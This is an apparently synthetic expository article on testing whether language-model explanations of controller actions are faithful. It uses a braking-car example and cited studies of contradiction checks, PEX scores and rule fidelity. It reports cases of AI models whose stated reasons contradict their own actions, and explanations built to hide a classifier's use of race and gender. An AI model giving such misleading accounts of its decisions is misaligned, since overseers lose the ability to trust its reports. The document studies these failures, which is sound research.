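# Testing whether a language model's explanations of a controller's actions are faithful

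## What is being explained, and what makes an explanation faithful

An automatic controller reads measurements and issues commands without waiting for a person. Cruise control is a simple example, and the software that steers a warehouse robot is a more complicated one. A controller's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions. Engineers used to write policies by hand, as formulas or rules. Many newer policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts a neural network until the rewards are high. Such a policy may work well, but nobody can tell from the network's weights why a car braked at a particular moment.

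An easy way to get an explanation in words is to describe the situation and the action to a large language model and ask for the reason. We call this model the explainer. It is usually separate from the policy, and its explanation is post hoc, meaning the explainer writes it after the policy has chosen the action, so the text cannot have influenced the choice. It is harder to establish whether the text reflects what led to the choice.

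### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses a version with a finite set S of states, each a description of the situation, and a set Act of actions. A transition function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. On a slippery grid, for instance, the action "right" might move the agent to the intended tile with probability 0.8 and to a neighbouring tile otherwise. Labels mark the states of interest, such as goals and unsafe states. The policy is a function π: S → Act, which picks one action for each state.

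"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy that likewise uses only the present state is memoryless. Reinforcement learning adds a reward function R to this framework, which encodes the behaviour the trainers want. Real sensors often measure only part of the state, and the policy then works from these observations.

States and actions can be ordinary things. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) includes a controller for mobile-phone antennas. Its state consists of interference, signal strength, throughput and the antenna's current tilt. Its three actions are to tilt the antenna up by one degree, tilt it down by one degree, or do nothing.

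### A braking controller

An invented controller, small enough to check by hand, makes the problem concrete. Its state has four entries: the distance to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed, the colour of the traffic light, and whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. It has two actions, brake and continue. The time gap is the distance divided by the closing speed, and the whole policy is one line:

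π(s) = brake, if the time gap is below 3 s or the light is red; otherwise continue.

The camera records pedestrians, so they appear in the state, but the rule makes no use of that entry.

Now suppose the vehicle ahead is 20 m away, the closing speed is 8 m/s, the light is green, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The time gap is 20/8 = 2.5 s, and the car brakes. When asked why, the explainer outputs "because of the pedestrian".

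That answer is false of this policy, but it is plausible because there was a pedestrian, the car did brake, and a careful driver might have braked for that reason. The error could hurt someone, since a passenger who believes the answer will expect the car to brake for the next pedestrian too. If the vehicle ahead is then 60 m away at the same closing speed, the gap is 7.5 s and the car does not brake. It is hard to see how anyone could discover such an error in a learned policy, which has no readable rule to check the answer against.

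### What the explainer has to go on

Explainers differ in what their designers give them. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, for example, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) gave language models raw logs of the last fifty steps of a failed landing in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game, with the state, action and reward at each step. An explainer might instead receive a description of how the policy generally behaves, like the ones *From Actions to Words* (2025) produces, scores for how much each feature of the state matters, or a simulator for experiments.

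A design from control engineering shows how many steps can lie between the controller and the prose. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, treat the controller as a closed box, u(x). Their software samples states from a region that the user cares about, feeds each one to the controller, and records the output. It then fits a simpler stand-in, a surrogate û(x), to those pairs. The surrogate is a fuzzy logic system, meaning a set of IF-THEN rules whose conditions ("the velocity is high") can hold to a degree. Its output is a weighted average,

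û(x) = Σ ωₙ(x) fₙ(x),

where fₙ is a linear formula belonging to rule n and ωₙ measures how strongly that rule's conditions hold. From the fitted surrogate the software computes a salience value for each state variable, which is its average coefficient across the rules, and a typical output for each rule. The language model receives these, along with any background knowledge that the user supplies, and writes the report. It never handles the controller itself.

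In the first case, the controller balances a pendulum on a cart, and nine rules link the pendulum's angle and angular velocity to the force on the cart. GPT-5.2's summary restates those rules mostly accurately, including that velocity counts for more than angle and that the force changes with both. But it also describes the controller as applying forces "to oppose the current motion" and behaving "like a damping-dominated stabilizer". The rules relate states to forces and don't specify what a force then does to the pendulum or what it is for. Those additions may well be right, but they came from background knowledge in the prompt or from the model's training.

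The second case is a wheeled robot that steers around obstacles. The surrogate's R² score, the share of variation in the robot's turning that it reproduces, ranged from 0.74 to 0.80 across four maps. So 20% to 26% of the variation was lost before a language model wrote any explanation. The surrogate's inputs also cover only the nearest obstacle, although the robot's state includes the positions of three. If the second-nearest obstacle affected the steering, an explanation based on those inputs could not include it.

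Yin and colleagues also report a measure they call faithfulness, the correlation between the salience values and each feature's approximate marginal contribution to the output. Its average per map was between 0.61 and 0.67, somewhat better than for the established methods they compared. This measure evaluates the numbers that go into the report. They separately tested small language models on choosing the right scale of explanation for a request, with 94.5 to 100 per cent accuracy, but they did not evaluate the sentences of the finished report. Those sentences can be inaccurate even when the numbers are on the same page. Their worked example for engineers describes smaller obstacle angles as "consistently" producing stronger turns. In the nine rules printed for that phase, a low obstacle angle always produces a stronger turn than a high one, but the full pattern holds at only one of the three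 levels of target angle. When the target angle is low, turning strength is 0.340 at a low obstacle angle and 0.360 at a medium one.

The way a language model works doesn't guarantee that its text will depend on any particular input. The model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment, given the text so far, and picks one using those probabilities. If the prompt mentions a braking car and a pedestrian, "because of the pedestrian" is a likely continuation under almost any policy the controller might have.

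Suntharamoorthy and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations draw on the data in the prompt or on memorized facts about a famous game. They removed every mention of Lunar Lander, reversed the representation of the state, and had GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 explain the 44 landing failures again. The overall quality of the explanations stayed stable or rose slightly. This is decent evidence that the models weren't merely reciting facts about Lunar Lander, but much weaker evidence that the explanations were true of the policy. GPT-5 graded the explanations without any querying of the policy. It used criteria such as coherence and helpfulness, and graded correctness by comparing each explanation with the recorded flight and a human-written explanation.

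### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a controller, an explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the action. The explanation "because of the pedestrian" is plausible but unfaithful. "Because the time gap was 2.5 seconds" is faithful, but a passenger who doesn't know about the 3-second threshold may find it less convincing.

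Jacovi and Goldberg wrote before the current generation of language models, but one of their examples resembles today's explainers. In it, a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about another model's decisions. They write that plausibility dominates in such a design and that "there is no faithfulness guarantee". They suggest that a convincing but false explanation of a prediction may be the worst case for a judge who is told that a defendant will reoffend.

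Asking people to rate explanations does not measure faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanations. Testing whether explanations help users do better at their task does not measure it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would perform better, although the highlights had no connection with how the system reached its answers.

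Correct answers are also a poor measure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning with an objective meant to promote faithfulness raised the agreement between the type of intervention a model stated in its reasoning and the correct type from 0.378 to 0.474. The paper warns against interpreting this as a gain in faithfulness. The model had become better at naming the correct type, which it could do whether or not that type had driven its decision.

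Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so a long enough search will find an input where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to know how faithful a method is, for which models and over which range of inputs. The gap explanation above is right for the state in which the car braked, but it doesn't explain the whole policy because it leaves out the red light.

### Four kinds of claim

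A short explanation usually contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. "Because of the pedestrian" can mean any of the following.

| Kind of claim | In the braking case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What the state contained | A pedestrian was standing at the kerb | True |
| What the policy responds to | A pedestrian at the kerb makes this policy brake | False |
| What would have happened otherwise | With the kerb empty and all else the same, the car would have driven on | False: the gap would still have been 2.5 s |
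| What the controller aims at | The car braked in order to protect the pedestrian | Nothing in the rule supports it |

The answer is convincing largely because of the first row. Anyone can check that the pedestrian was there, and a true detail makes the claims that come with it easier to believe.

The second and third kinds of claim are similar, but one can be true when the other is false. Suppose the light had been red and the gap 2.5 s. The policy responds to the gap, but the car would have braked for the light even with a longer gap. The condition "all else the same" also matters. Suppose the vehicle ahead had slowed down for the pedestrian, which shortened the gap. If the whole scene were replayed from the start with an empty kerb, the car might not have braked. "Because of the pedestrian" would then be true as a history of the scene but false as an account of the policy.

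Claims about aims are the hardest to assess. The person who wrote the braking rule had a purpose, but the rule itself is a comparison and a colour check. A learned policy's reward function records what the trainers wanted, but the policy may have learned something else that earned the same reward. In an example from Yin and colleagues, an imagined engineer concludes that the robot "intentionally increases steering effort" when an obstacle blocks its path, and that it is operating on the principle "Avoid collision first". They measured stronger turning when the obstacle lay ahead, and the claim about intention is an interpretation of that pattern. It adds something testable only if it implies how the robot will act in situations the pattern doesn't cover.

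### True to the policy, the environment or the model itself

Papers on the subject also use "faithful" in different senses. An explanation can be faithful to the policy, meaning that it correctly identifies what in the state determines the action. It can be faithful to the environment, meaning that it correctly describes what actions lead to. When a model explains its own decision, the explanation can also be faithful to the computation that produced the decision.

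Gross and Spieker test whether explanations are correct about the environment. They break an explanation into claims such as "this action is suboptimal" or "this state is a dead end", and grade the explainer's answers on such points against optimal behaviour. "Without braking, the car would have reached the vehicle ahead in 2.5 seconds" is such a claim, and it is correct if the closing speed stays constant, even if the controller brakes at random. They regard passing these tests as necessary for faithfully explaining any policy, which seems too strong. "The gap was below the 3-second threshold" explains the braking completely, and an explainer could get it right without knowing which states are dangerous. The condition does hold for explanations that appeal to danger or good outcomes, as a great many do in practice.

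An explanation can be faithful to the policy and still be wrong about how the controller computes its actions, because a policy only maps states to actions. Two programs could implement the braking rule, one checking the light first and the other checking the gap first. They would brake in the same states, so someone who can observe only the controller's actions cannot tell them apart. An explanation of which inputs matter fits both programs, but an explanation of the order of the checks fits only one. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two braking programs are a trivial counterexample.

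The third sense applies when the explainer and the decision-maker are the same model, as in robots whose models write out reasons before acting. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes mechanistic faithfulness, which can be established only by intervening on the intermediate steps, from behavioural faithfulness, which can be assessed from the written reasoning and the actions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that critics go further, arguing that many tests of free-text explanations measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, because they do not establish that the same internal computation produced both the answer and the explanation. This problem does not arise for a separate explainer, whose text could accurately reflect its own computation and still be false about the car.

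### What a check requires

The practical difference between the checks is how much access they require, and for many deployed systems access is the scarce thing.

- The text alone is enough to look for contradictions, either within one explanation or between several. A member of the public with a screenshot could do it.
- Recorded actions allow a comparison between the stated reason and what the policy did in other states. The log must contain the relevant ones: if every recorded pedestrian happened to coincide with a short gap, the record fits the false explanation as well as the true one.
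- The right to query the policy removes that dependence on luck. The tester chooses a state, such as a pedestrian and an open road, and reads off the action.
- A formal model of the environment, with its states and transition probabilities written out, lets software compute exactly what each action leads to. It is the right tool for claims about danger and success, though few real roads come with one.
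- A simulator lets the tester change one feature of a scene, run the controller again from there, and watch what follows, including effects that reach the controller by way of other vehicles.

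## Checking an explanation for contradictions

A tester can look for contradictions using only the text of an explanation, but must first know what each statement asserts, which ordinary prose often leaves unclear. Checks that use the policy or a simulator have the same problem, because the tester must know what a stated reason means before comparing it with an action.

### Turning prose into claims

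Suppose the explainer writes, "The vehicle ahead was only 2.5 seconds away, under the 3-second limit, so the car braked to keep everyone safe." A parser splits the sentence into claims. Each claim contains a feature of the state, a value or threshold, and any action mentioned.

| Words | Feature | Value or threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "only 2.5 seconds away" | time gap | 2.5 s | none |
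| "under the 3-second limit, so the car braked" | time gap | below 3 s | brake |
| "to keep everyone safe" | none | none | brake |

The last row contains nothing a tester can check. The middle row is ambiguous, so the parser has to choose between two readings. The word "so" could mean that a gap below 3 s always makes this car brake, or only that the gap, together with conditions the sentence leaves out, made it brake on this occasion.

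Vague explanations can't be tested. "The car braked because the situation called for caution" names no feature of the scene, and no arrangement of vehicles and lights would make it false. "The vehicle ahead was close" can't be tested until someone defines "close." An explainer that produces only such sentences will never contradict itself, so a score based on contradictions alone rewards vagueness. It is better to count testable claims as well, and to treat an explanation that has none as untested.

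The parser is often a language model too, and it makes its own mistakes. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, had three language models grade explanations of a lunar-landing program and then examined the graders' errors. The graders treated "assists rightward movement" as contradicting "increases rightward movement", and "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". They also accepted vague phrases such as "the action stabilizes rotation" when a precise, correct statement appeared nearby. Human experts had marked 12 explanations as only partly sound, and the graders agreed on one of them.

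The researchers replaced the ambiguous words in some explanations with the exact terms from the grading instructions, and cut the other explanations down to their vague parts. The graders then got 85% of these borderline cases right. Misreadings of wording also largely disappeared when the grader and explainer came from the same model family, but two related models might also share a misreading. A simple precaution is to store the original words next to each extracted claim, so that a person can spot a reversed direction or a condition that the parser entered twice.

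### Four ways to contradict

A single explanation can contradict itself, as in "The gap was 2.5 seconds, above the 3-second threshold, so the car braked." Since 2.5 is less than 3, this explanation is wrong whatever the car did.

The reason an explanation gives can contradict the action it explains, as in "The road was clear and there was no need to slow down, so the car braked." Each half could be true, but the first half is a reason not to brake.

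**Across explanations.** Two explanations that give the same reason for opposite actions contradict each other only if "because" means that the reason was enough by itself. For example, a model might say "The car braked because the vehicle ahead was 20 m away" and, an hour later, "The car did not brake because the vehicle ahead was 20 m away." Under the braking rule, both explanations could be incomplete rather than false, since neither mentions the closing speed. The car brakes at a closing speed of 8 m/s, where 20 m is a gap of 2.5 s, but continues at 4 m/s, where the gap is 5 s.

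An explanation can contradict physics or operating rules. For example, "The car braked so that it would reach the vehicle ahead sooner" reverses the effect of braking, and "The car braked because the light was green" conflicts with the rules of the road.

Once the claims are formal, a logic solver can do much of this checking. A solver is a program that takes a set of statements and either finds values that make them all true or proves that none exist. It can detect the contradiction in "gap = 2.5 and gap > 3" without further information. To compare explanations, it also needs the premises that the stated reasons are sufficient and that the policy always picks the same action in the same state. To check explanations against physics and operating rules, someone has to write those rules as formulas. Contradictions between a reason and its action are the hardest to detect automatically, since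 "no need to slow down" conflicts with "brake" only after someone has added a rule that connects them. The solver also can't check whether the parser interpreted the sentence correctly.

Little work of this kind has been published on controllers. The nearest precedent is a 2023 method by Sia and colleagues, which turned explanations into logical predicates and checked whether a model's answers on altered inputs agreed with them. It worked only for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because it relied on the fixed templates in one dataset.

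### Language models running a heater

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) give real examples of several of these contradictions. They had five language models, ranging from the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to GPT-4o, control the temperature in a box measuring 50 × 50 × 60 cm. Every minute for about six hours, a model received the temperature inside, the temperature outside and the target, and returned a heater setting from 0 to 1, a fan setting of on or off, and a short explanation. The same model therefore chose the actions and explained them.

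There were four scenarios. In one, the models could use the heater and fan freely. In another, they were prompted to put minimizing heater use first, ahead of accuracy, and in a third, to do the same for the fan. In the last, the two best models, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, could test plans for the next ten minutes in a physics simulation before acting.

The researchers compared the explanations on five dimensions:

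- robustness to misinterpretation, meaning that the model has the effects of the heater and fan the right way round;
- coherence, meaning that the action matches the explanation;
- depth, meaning that the explanation goes beyond "too cold, so more heat";
- cohesiveness, meaning that it connects the heater and fan, the temperature error and the goal;
- temporal reasoning, meaning that it takes account of how the temperature will develop.

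Coherence tests whether the stated reason is consistent with the action, and robustness to misinterpretation tests whether the explanation is consistent with the physics. The other three criteria mostly give higher scores to fuller explanations, which may be no more accurate.

The smallest models made obvious errors. Gemma-3 wrote that "the fan needs to be turned on to increase the temperature", although its prompt included the fact that the fan lowers it. With the box at 25 °C and a target of 20 °C, Phi-4 Mini set the heater to full and wrote "increase heater to reduce temperature". With the box on target, it wrote "no action needed" but switched the fan on. Mistral, told to spare the heater, proposed using the fan "to reduce the temperature" in a box that was already 3 °C too cold.

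Østensen and colleagues give no counts of such errors, only words like "rarely" and "occasionally". They report that the two strongest models' explanations always matched their actions, but some of the examples they print show otherwise. In one, GPT-4o gives the previous heater setting as 0.40, writes that it can "slightly reduce" the setting, and then raises it to 0.50. In another, it proposes to reduce the heater to zero but submits a plan that starts at 0.50. Qwen-3 contradicts itself within a single explanation, giving the box's temperature first as 0.4 °C below target and then as 0.2 °C below. These errors are easy to overlook in fluent text, but a program that compared the numbers would have caught them.

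The study also contains a good example of how a check against physics can go wrong. The researchers' simulation uses the equation

dT/dt = H/(ρVCₚ) − F(T − Tₐ)/V,

where T is the temperature inside, Tₐ the temperature outside, H the heating power, F the airflow from the fan, V the volume of the box, and ρ and Cₚ the density and heat capacity of air. The fan term cools the box only when T is above Tₐ, so even "the fan lowers the temperature" holds under a condition. With the heater and fan both off, the right-hand side is zero and the temperature never changes, because the equation assumes that no heat escapes through the walls.

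GPT-4o was controlling a box at 25 °C, with the target and the surroundings both at 20 °C. When its prompt told it to limit fan use, it left everything off and explained that the temperature would fall on its own. A solver using this equation would report a contradiction, because the equation ignores the heat that real walls leak. GPT-4o's explanation was more realistic than the equation.

### Measuring whether a reason favours one answer

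The check across explanations can also produce a score. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025), start from the idea that an explanation can't faithfully support both an answer and its opposite. They show GPT-4 explaining why a hotel review is genuine and why the same review is fake, and pointing to its positive language both times. Their measure, PEX (prediction-explanation consistency), is the weight of evidence that an explanation e provides for an answer a to a question q, compared with the opposite answer ¬a:

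C(e) = log [ M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a) ].

M is the probability that the language model assigns. The probability of a whole passage of text is hard to estimate and depends on its length, so in their experiments Zhao and Daumé use a version derived with Bayes' rule:

C(e) = log O(a | q, e) − log O(a | q),

where O, the odds, is the model's probability for an answer divided by its probability for the opposite one. The score is therefore the change in the log-odds once the explanation is in the prompt. If the probability of "brake" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the odds rise from 1 to 9 and the score is ln 9, or about 2.2. Zhao and Daumé call scores above 2 consistent and scores below zero inconsistent.

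PEX was tested on explanations from models classifying hotel and product reviews as genuine or fake, a task very different from control. Scores were below zero for 62% of Yi-1.5's explanations, 75% of Llama-2's and 86% of Mistral's. Training the models to prefer their own higher-scoring explanations raised the average scores by 1.8 to 6.6 points, though three of the six averages stayed below zero. The new explanations were also 1.5 to 9.7 points better at helping a second model learn to predict the first model's answers, which is some evidence that the score measures something useful.

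A score can be negative even when the model still strongly favours the same answer. For example, a model whose confidence drops from 99% to 95% when the explanation is added to its prompt scores −1.65. Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned their models on the review task, which tends to make a model very confident, and then added the explanation in a prompt with a different format, so some of the drop may come from the change of format. They compared three formats and found moderate to strong agreement in how these ranked the explanations, but a ranking doesn't show where zero should be on the scale.

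PEX also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. When the explainer is separate from the controller, those probabilities come from the explainer. The explanation "Because of the pedestrian" would probably get a high score, since a language model assigns a high probability to cars braking for pedestrians.

### Soundness and fidelity

Belouadah and colleagues included some information about the policy itself in their prompts. They trained one policy to land the spacecraft in Lunar Lander and another to balance a pole on a cart. Language models then explained the policies' actions in 15 states from each game. The prompt contained the state, the action, the game's mechanics, a list of common mistakes, and attribution scores estimating how much each feature had contributed to the policy's choice.

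Human experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and from 0 to 2 for fidelity. Soundness is whether the explanation describes the action's effect correctly and connects it to the agent's goal. Fidelity is whether it names the features with the highest attribution scores. "The left engine is fired to counter right tilt" gets 0 for soundness because that engine counters a left tilt. "The left engine helps stabilize the lander" gets 1 because it is true but too vague.

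The average soundness marks for Lunar Lander varied widely with the explainer and the method:

| Explainer | Single attempt | Repeated critique and revision | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
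| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The pole-balancing task was easier, and GPT-4o averaged 1.78 on it with single attempts. Fine-tuning on only 500 examples per game raised the smallest model's score close to the highest in the table, so a low score may mean only that a model hasn't learned the game's mechanics.

Fidelity is a weaker test than its name suggests. An explanation that scores 0 for soundness also gets 0 for fidelity, and in the single attempts at Lunar Lander, average soundness and fidelity never differ by more than 0.03. The explainer was also given the attribution scores in its prompt. A high fidelity score therefore shows that the explainer used these attributions, which are only as reliable as the method that produced them. Still, the attributions came from the policy's own network, so fidelity connects the explanation to the policy,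 which a search for contradictions in the text can't do.

The automatic graders also look weaker on closer inspection. They matched the experts' soundness marks 76% of the time and the fidelity marks 72% of the time. But the experts gave most explanations a 2, so a grader that always answered 2 would have matched them 75% and 71% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, below the 0.77 in the paper's abstract. The graders caught 66% of the unsound explanations. They also caught 76 of another 95 that the researchers created by planting errors in correct explanations.

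### Does consistency show faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these should be called tests of self-consistency, not faithfulness. Most tests of models that explain their own answers change the input and check whether the new answer fits the old explanation. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, this measures whether the outputs agree, which they can do even when separate internal processes produce them. A model could also use the same parameters for the answer and the explanation and still produce a contradiction. They conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

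They ran eight existing tests and a new one on 11 models. Tests of a single property should roughly agree, but on one task the existing tests rated between 1% and 65% of the explanations from the same Llama 2 model as faithful. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored close to 0% on some tests and 100% on others because it did not respond to the changes in its input, which some tests count as a failure and others as a pass.

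Parcalabescu and Frank's new measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the model's answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It estimates these contributions by hiding parts of the input. Nearly all the average scores fell between −0.2 and 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. Parcalabescu and Frank consider CC-SHAP a step closer to the model's internal workings, but they still call it a measure of self-consistency.

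In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a much larger scale, with over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations. They ranked the words of each question by their importance for the answer and again by their importance for the explanation, then measured how well the rankings matched. The average correlations were between 0.11 and 0.22 with one attribution method, LIME, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with another, layer integrated gradients. Admoni and colleagues note that an explanation can score well on PEX while depending on different parts of the input than the answer does. Their comparison can detect this, so it improves on looking at outputs alone.

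However, the two attribution methods disagree. When each was used to pick which of five explanations best matched an answer, they gave the same result about 20% of the time, which is no better than chance. Training a model to score better on one method mostly didn't improve its scores on the other. Until it is clear which method is right, if either is, a good match is weak evidence of faithfulness.

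*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help others predict what the models will do. It also describes a model that explained its decision about whether a car should swerve, then acted against that explanation when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. Explanations can evidently be badly misleading in a particular case even if they are useful on average.

With a separate explainer, even a perfect score on these measures would leave open whether the text is true of the car.

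### A false explanation that passes and a true one that fails

The explanation "because of the pedestrian" is false of the braking controller, but it passes all four checks. It makes a single claim, so it can't contradict itself. A pedestrian at the kerb is a sensible reason to brake, and braking for one breaks no law of physics or traffic. Comparing it with other explanations won't reveal the error either, as long as the explainer gives a different reason, such as "because the road ahead was clear", when the car drives past a pedestrian.

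A true explanation can fail a check for contradictions if the policy itself is faulty or random. Suppose a badly trained policy brakes at a gap of 2.5 s but continues at 1.5 s. "The car continued because the gap was 1.5 s" would accurately report a dangerous fault, but a check against operating rules would reject it. Belouadah and colleagues' marking scheme has the same problem. It lists "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad" as an example of an explanation that deserves 0 because it contradicts the agent's goal, but the explanation would be right if the agent had learned to do that. A policy that sometimes chooses at random could also brake once and continue once in identical states, and accurate explanations would have to describe the situation the same way both times.

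True statements can't contradict one another, so in these cases the conflict comes from an assumption the checker added, either that the controller acts sensibly or that it always does the same thing in the same state. An engineer looking for a fault needs to question both assumptions. A contradiction is therefore a reason to check what the controller did before discarding the explanation, which may describe the fault accurately.

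## Comparing the stated reasons with the policy's recorded actions

The explanation "because of the pedestrian" passes every check on its text, but a tester can also compare it with a log of the controller's actions. If pedestrians make the car brake, the car should also have braked in other logged states with a pedestrian, and the tester can count how often it did.

### From a sentence to a score

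The procedure has three steps:

1. Rewrite the explanation as an if-then rule. "The car braked because of the pedestrian" becomes "if there is a pedestrian, brake; otherwise continue".
2. Apply the rule to each state in the log, ignoring the recorded action.
3. Compare the rule's action with the policy's action in each state.

The tester added the words "otherwise continue" because the explanation doesn't cover what the car does when the kerb is empty. Without those words, the rule applies only to states with a pedestrian.

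Suppose the log has 1,000 steps, 200 of them with a pedestrian at the kerb. The car braked in 180 of those 200 steps and in 40 of the other 800.

| | Policy braked | Policy continued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (rule picks "brake") | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No pedestrian (rule picks "continue") | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

These counts give the usual measures:

- Accuracy is the share of steps in which the rule and the policy agree, (180 + 760)/1,000 = 94%. This is the rule fidelity.
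- Precision for braking is the share of the rule's "brake" steps in which the policy also braked, 180/200 = 90%.
- Recall for braking is the share of the policy's braking steps that the rule gets right, 180/220 = 82%.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is 86% here. It is low whenever either of them is low.
- Coverage is the share of states that some rule addresses. It is 100% here, but would be 20% without "otherwise continue".
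- Duplicated conditions are conditions listed under more than one action, such as "the vehicle ahead is close" under both "brake" and "continue".

By these measures the explanation looks good, although the policy ignores pedestrians entirely.

### Why a false explanation scores 94%

Pedestrians tend to wait at crossings, where lights turn red and traffic slows down. In this log, 180 of the 200 steps with a pedestrian also had a red light or a time gap below 3 seconds, and the car braked because of the light or the gap. In the other 20, the light was green and the road was open. The crossing is a confounder, a third factor that makes a feature and an action occur together when the feature doesn't cause the action.

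If the log records the gap and the light, the tester can group the steps by them.

| | Braked, with a pedestrian | Braked, without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Red light or gap below 3 s | 180 of 180 | 40 of 40 |
| Green light and longer gap | 0 of 20 | 0 of 760 |

Within each row, the pedestrian makes no difference to the controller's action. The tester could see this only because they thought to group the steps by these features and the log contained steps with and without a pedestrian in each group. If pedestrians had appeared in exactly the steps with a red light or a short gap, the false rule would have scored 100% and two of the table's four cells would have been empty. The tester would then need to choose states that separate the causes, or intervene on the scene.

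Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. They define the fidelity of an explanation E to a model B as

1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) = E_p(x)[ℓ(E(x), B(x))].

The average is over situations x drawn from a distribution p(x). If the loss ℓ is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match, fidelity is the accuracy defined above. An explanation can have a fidelity of 1 and still name none of the features the model uses, if the features it names carry enough information to reconstruct the ones the model uses.

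An explanation can closely match a classifier's decisions and still hide the reasons for them. "How do I fool you?" (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) demonstrates this with a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. Software searched for an explanation that closely imitated the classifier but left out those two features and included ones that users would approve of, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing this explanation than after seeing the classifier itself.

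For controllers, the accuracy depends heavily on the distribution p(x) in the formula. Suppose the same car spends the next day on streets where people often stand at the kerb beside an open road. The log again has 200 steps with a pedestrian and 800 without. The car again brakes in 40 of the 800 steps without a pedestrian, but in only 20 of the 200 with one. The pedestrian rule agrees with the policy in 20 + 760 = 780 steps, so its accuracy has dropped from 94% to 78%, though neither the policy nor the explanation has changed.

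Accuracy also depends on the base rate, meaning how common each action is. On the first day the car continued in 780 of the 1,000 steps, so the rule "never brake" would have scored 78% without using the state. On the second day it would have scored 94%. An accuracy of 94% is therefore 16 points better than "never brake" on the first day but no better on the second. A report of rule fidelity should always include the score from predicting the most common action at every step. Recall also helps, because "never brake" has a recall of zero for braking. Averaged over both actions, recall on the first day is 50% for "never brake" and 90% for the pedestrian rule. Neither the base-rate comparison nor recall corrects for confounding.

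A true explanation can have lower accuracy than a false one. Suppose the gap was below 3 seconds in 130 of the first day's 220 braking steps, and the other 90 had only a red light. The explanation "because the gap was below 3 seconds" becomes a rule that misses those 90 steps, so its accuracy is 91%. A tester who ranked explanations by accuracy would prefer the false one that cites the pedestrian. Precision is a better clue. It is 100% for the gap rule, because a reason that is always sufficient for braking never produces a false "brake".

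### Extracting rules from trained policies

Terra and colleagues, in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, applied the check to reinforcement learning policies for three games and the simulated antenna network. The games were Cart-Pole, in which the policy balances a pole on a cart; Lunar Lander; and Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The researchers logged at least 10,000 steps for each policy.

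The method first uses functions called predicates to turn measurements into categories, such as "low" or "high" signal strength. An expert can choose the thresholds between categories, or the software can fit a small decision tree that predicts the action from one feature and use the values at which the tree splits. With two categories, the tree's thresholds gave an average accuracy of 49.0% on Lunar Lander, compared with 33.8% when each feature was split at its median.

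The software then takes all the states in which the policy chose a particular action and groups similar ones with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In each cluster, it keeps the most frequent combinations of categories, up to a chosen share of the cluster. A feature goes into the cluster's condition only if it has the same category in every combination kept. For each action, the software joins the clusters' conditions, such as "signal strength is low AND throughput is low", with "OR". A share of 70% gave the highest average accuracy, 67.4%. Keeping every combination reduced it to 63.1%, because rare states made the conditions less precise.

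The same condition can appear under several actions, so each rule also needs a weight. Let N be the number of logged steps, N_c the number that satisfy condition c, N_a the number in which the policy took action a, and N_ca the number with both. Terra and colleagues tried four weights:

- w₁ = N_ca/N_a
- w₂ = N_ca/N_c
- w₃ = N_ca/N
- w₄ = w₁ × w₃

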